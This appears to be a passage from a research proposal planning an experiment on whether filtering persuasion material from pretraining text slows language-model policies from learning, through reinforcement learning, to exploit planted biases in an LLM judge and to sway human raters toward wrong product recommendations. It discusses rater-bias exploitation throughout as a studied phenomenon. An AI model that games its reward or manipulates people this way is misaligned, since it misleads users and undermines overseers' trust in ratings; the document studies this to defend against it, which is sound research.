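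In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. They released 25 copies of the language model BERT, pretrained with different seeds, and a method for drawing conclusions about the procedure. The method repeatedly draws a random sample of the pretrained models and of the test examples and recalculates the result each time, so the spread of the results reflects chance variation in both. For the persuasion filter, the experimenters would sample pretrained models, then sample runs within each model.

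Giving a filtered model and a placebo model the same initial weights might make the comparison more precise, but it probably wouldn't help much. Yang and Park combined the initial weights of some models with the document orders of others. A model's original success didn't predict how well its weights did with other orders, or how well its order did with other weights. Filtering also changes the document order. Sellam and colleagues recommend assuming no correlation between models that don't share a checkpoint, which at worst makes the conclusion too cautious.

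O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 15,600 GPU hours each, so eight similar pretrained models would take about 125,000. If GPU hours scale with the number of parameters times the amount of text, a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens would take about 400 hours, and eight would take about 3,300. Such small models may be too weak to use a suited appeal at all, in which case the filter would have nothing to remove. The unfiltered corpus needs only one or two models, because the extra effect is measured by comparing the filtered policies with the placebo.

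### How the removed knowledge could return

O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to follow instructions, because their tests only required answers to single questions. A policy that gives shopping advice does need this training, and ordinary instruction data contain sales letters, negotiation tips and plenty of flattery, often written by models trained on unfiltered text. Using the same data for every policy keeps the comparison fair but may erase the difference that the experiment is meant to measure. The experimenters could filter the instruction data too, and also train a copy of each filtered model on the unfiltered version. If the advantage of filtering disappeared in those copies, a developer would gain little from filtering only the pretraining text.

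**Relearning from reward.** Reinforcement learning is supposed to teach the policy the planted tactic. But if the policy also recovers the wider subject of persuasion, using it again to test another bias becomes a problem. Each run should therefore start from a fresh copy of the original policy. A deliberate second round would still be informative. After a filtered policy has learned the anchor bias, the experimenters could remove that bonus and plant suited appeal instead. If the policy then learned suited appeal as fast as a placebo policy with the same history, training with a single flawed rater would have been enough to undo the filter.

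Prompts can reveal a bias without naming it. Product descriptions taken from a real shop might include "was £900, now £450", which would demonstrate anchoring in every training prompt. The descriptions should therefore contain only specifications and one price. The judge's written reasoning must also be hidden from the policy, which should receive only a score.

The clean judge may also reward anchoring slightly on its own, which would affect only the persuasion-dependent runs. Training each pretrained model once without any bonus would reveal this.

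### People as the last raters

The final stage is a blind, timed check of whether a difference found against the judge matters to people. Participants decide whether the recommended product is the best fit for the buyer. As many participants as possible should share the fear described in the prompt, because an appeal to a fear they don't have may have little effect on them.

The experiment measures how often people accept a wrong recommendation, and the arbitrary biases again serve as controls. Suppose people accept 60% of the wrong recommendations from placebo policies trained on the persuasion-dependent biases, and 50% from filtered policies trained on the same biases. For policies trained on the arbitrary biases, suppose they accept 45% and 44%. The extra effect is then (60 − 50) − (45 − 44) = 9 percentage points. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 970 wrong recommendations in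 each of the four groups, or roughly 190 hours of judging at three minutes each. The answers should come from all the pretrained models, for the same reason as before.

A difference between the finished policies could come from how often they use a tactic or how well they use it. To separate the two, the experimenters should also save the policies at regular intervals during training and compare a filtered and a placebo policy at points where the judge detects the tactic equally often. If people still accept fewer wrong recommendations from the filtered policy, the judge recognizes its use of the tactic but people find it less convincing.

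### What each pattern of results would support

The first two columns compare the filtered policies with the placebo policies.

| Persuasion-dependent biases | Arbitrary biases | Human raters | What this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later onset, lower ceiling | No difference | Accept fewer wrong recommendations | The strong form of the hypothesis |
| Later onset, same ceiling | No difference | No difference by the end | The rival view: reward teaches the tactics, and the filter only buys time |
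| Later onset | Later by the same ratio | Either | The filter removed something generally useful, not specifically knowledge of persuasion |
| Later onset, lower ceiling | No difference | No difference | The filter protects the LLM judge but not people |
| No difference | No difference | No difference | Other text supplies what these tactics need, or the filter failed |
| Earlier onset | No difference | Accept more wrong recommendations | The filter backfired |
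| No exploitation with any corpus | No exploitation with any corpus | Not tested | Nothing about the filter |

Interpreting the fifth row requires the measurements taken before reinforcement learning. If the filtered policies could still choose the right tactic when told only the goal, the filter had failed and the experiment hadn't tested the hypothesis. If they couldn't, but exploited the biases as quickly as the unfiltered policies, reward was enough to teach the tactics without that knowledge.

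A finding of "no difference" also needs a margin. With the 40 runs described above, a measured ratio of exactly 1 would have a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.6, even before allowing for random variation in pretraining. The filter could still be delaying onset by half, so the experimenters should decide in advance the largest delay that would not matter and plan enough pretrained models to rule out a longer one.
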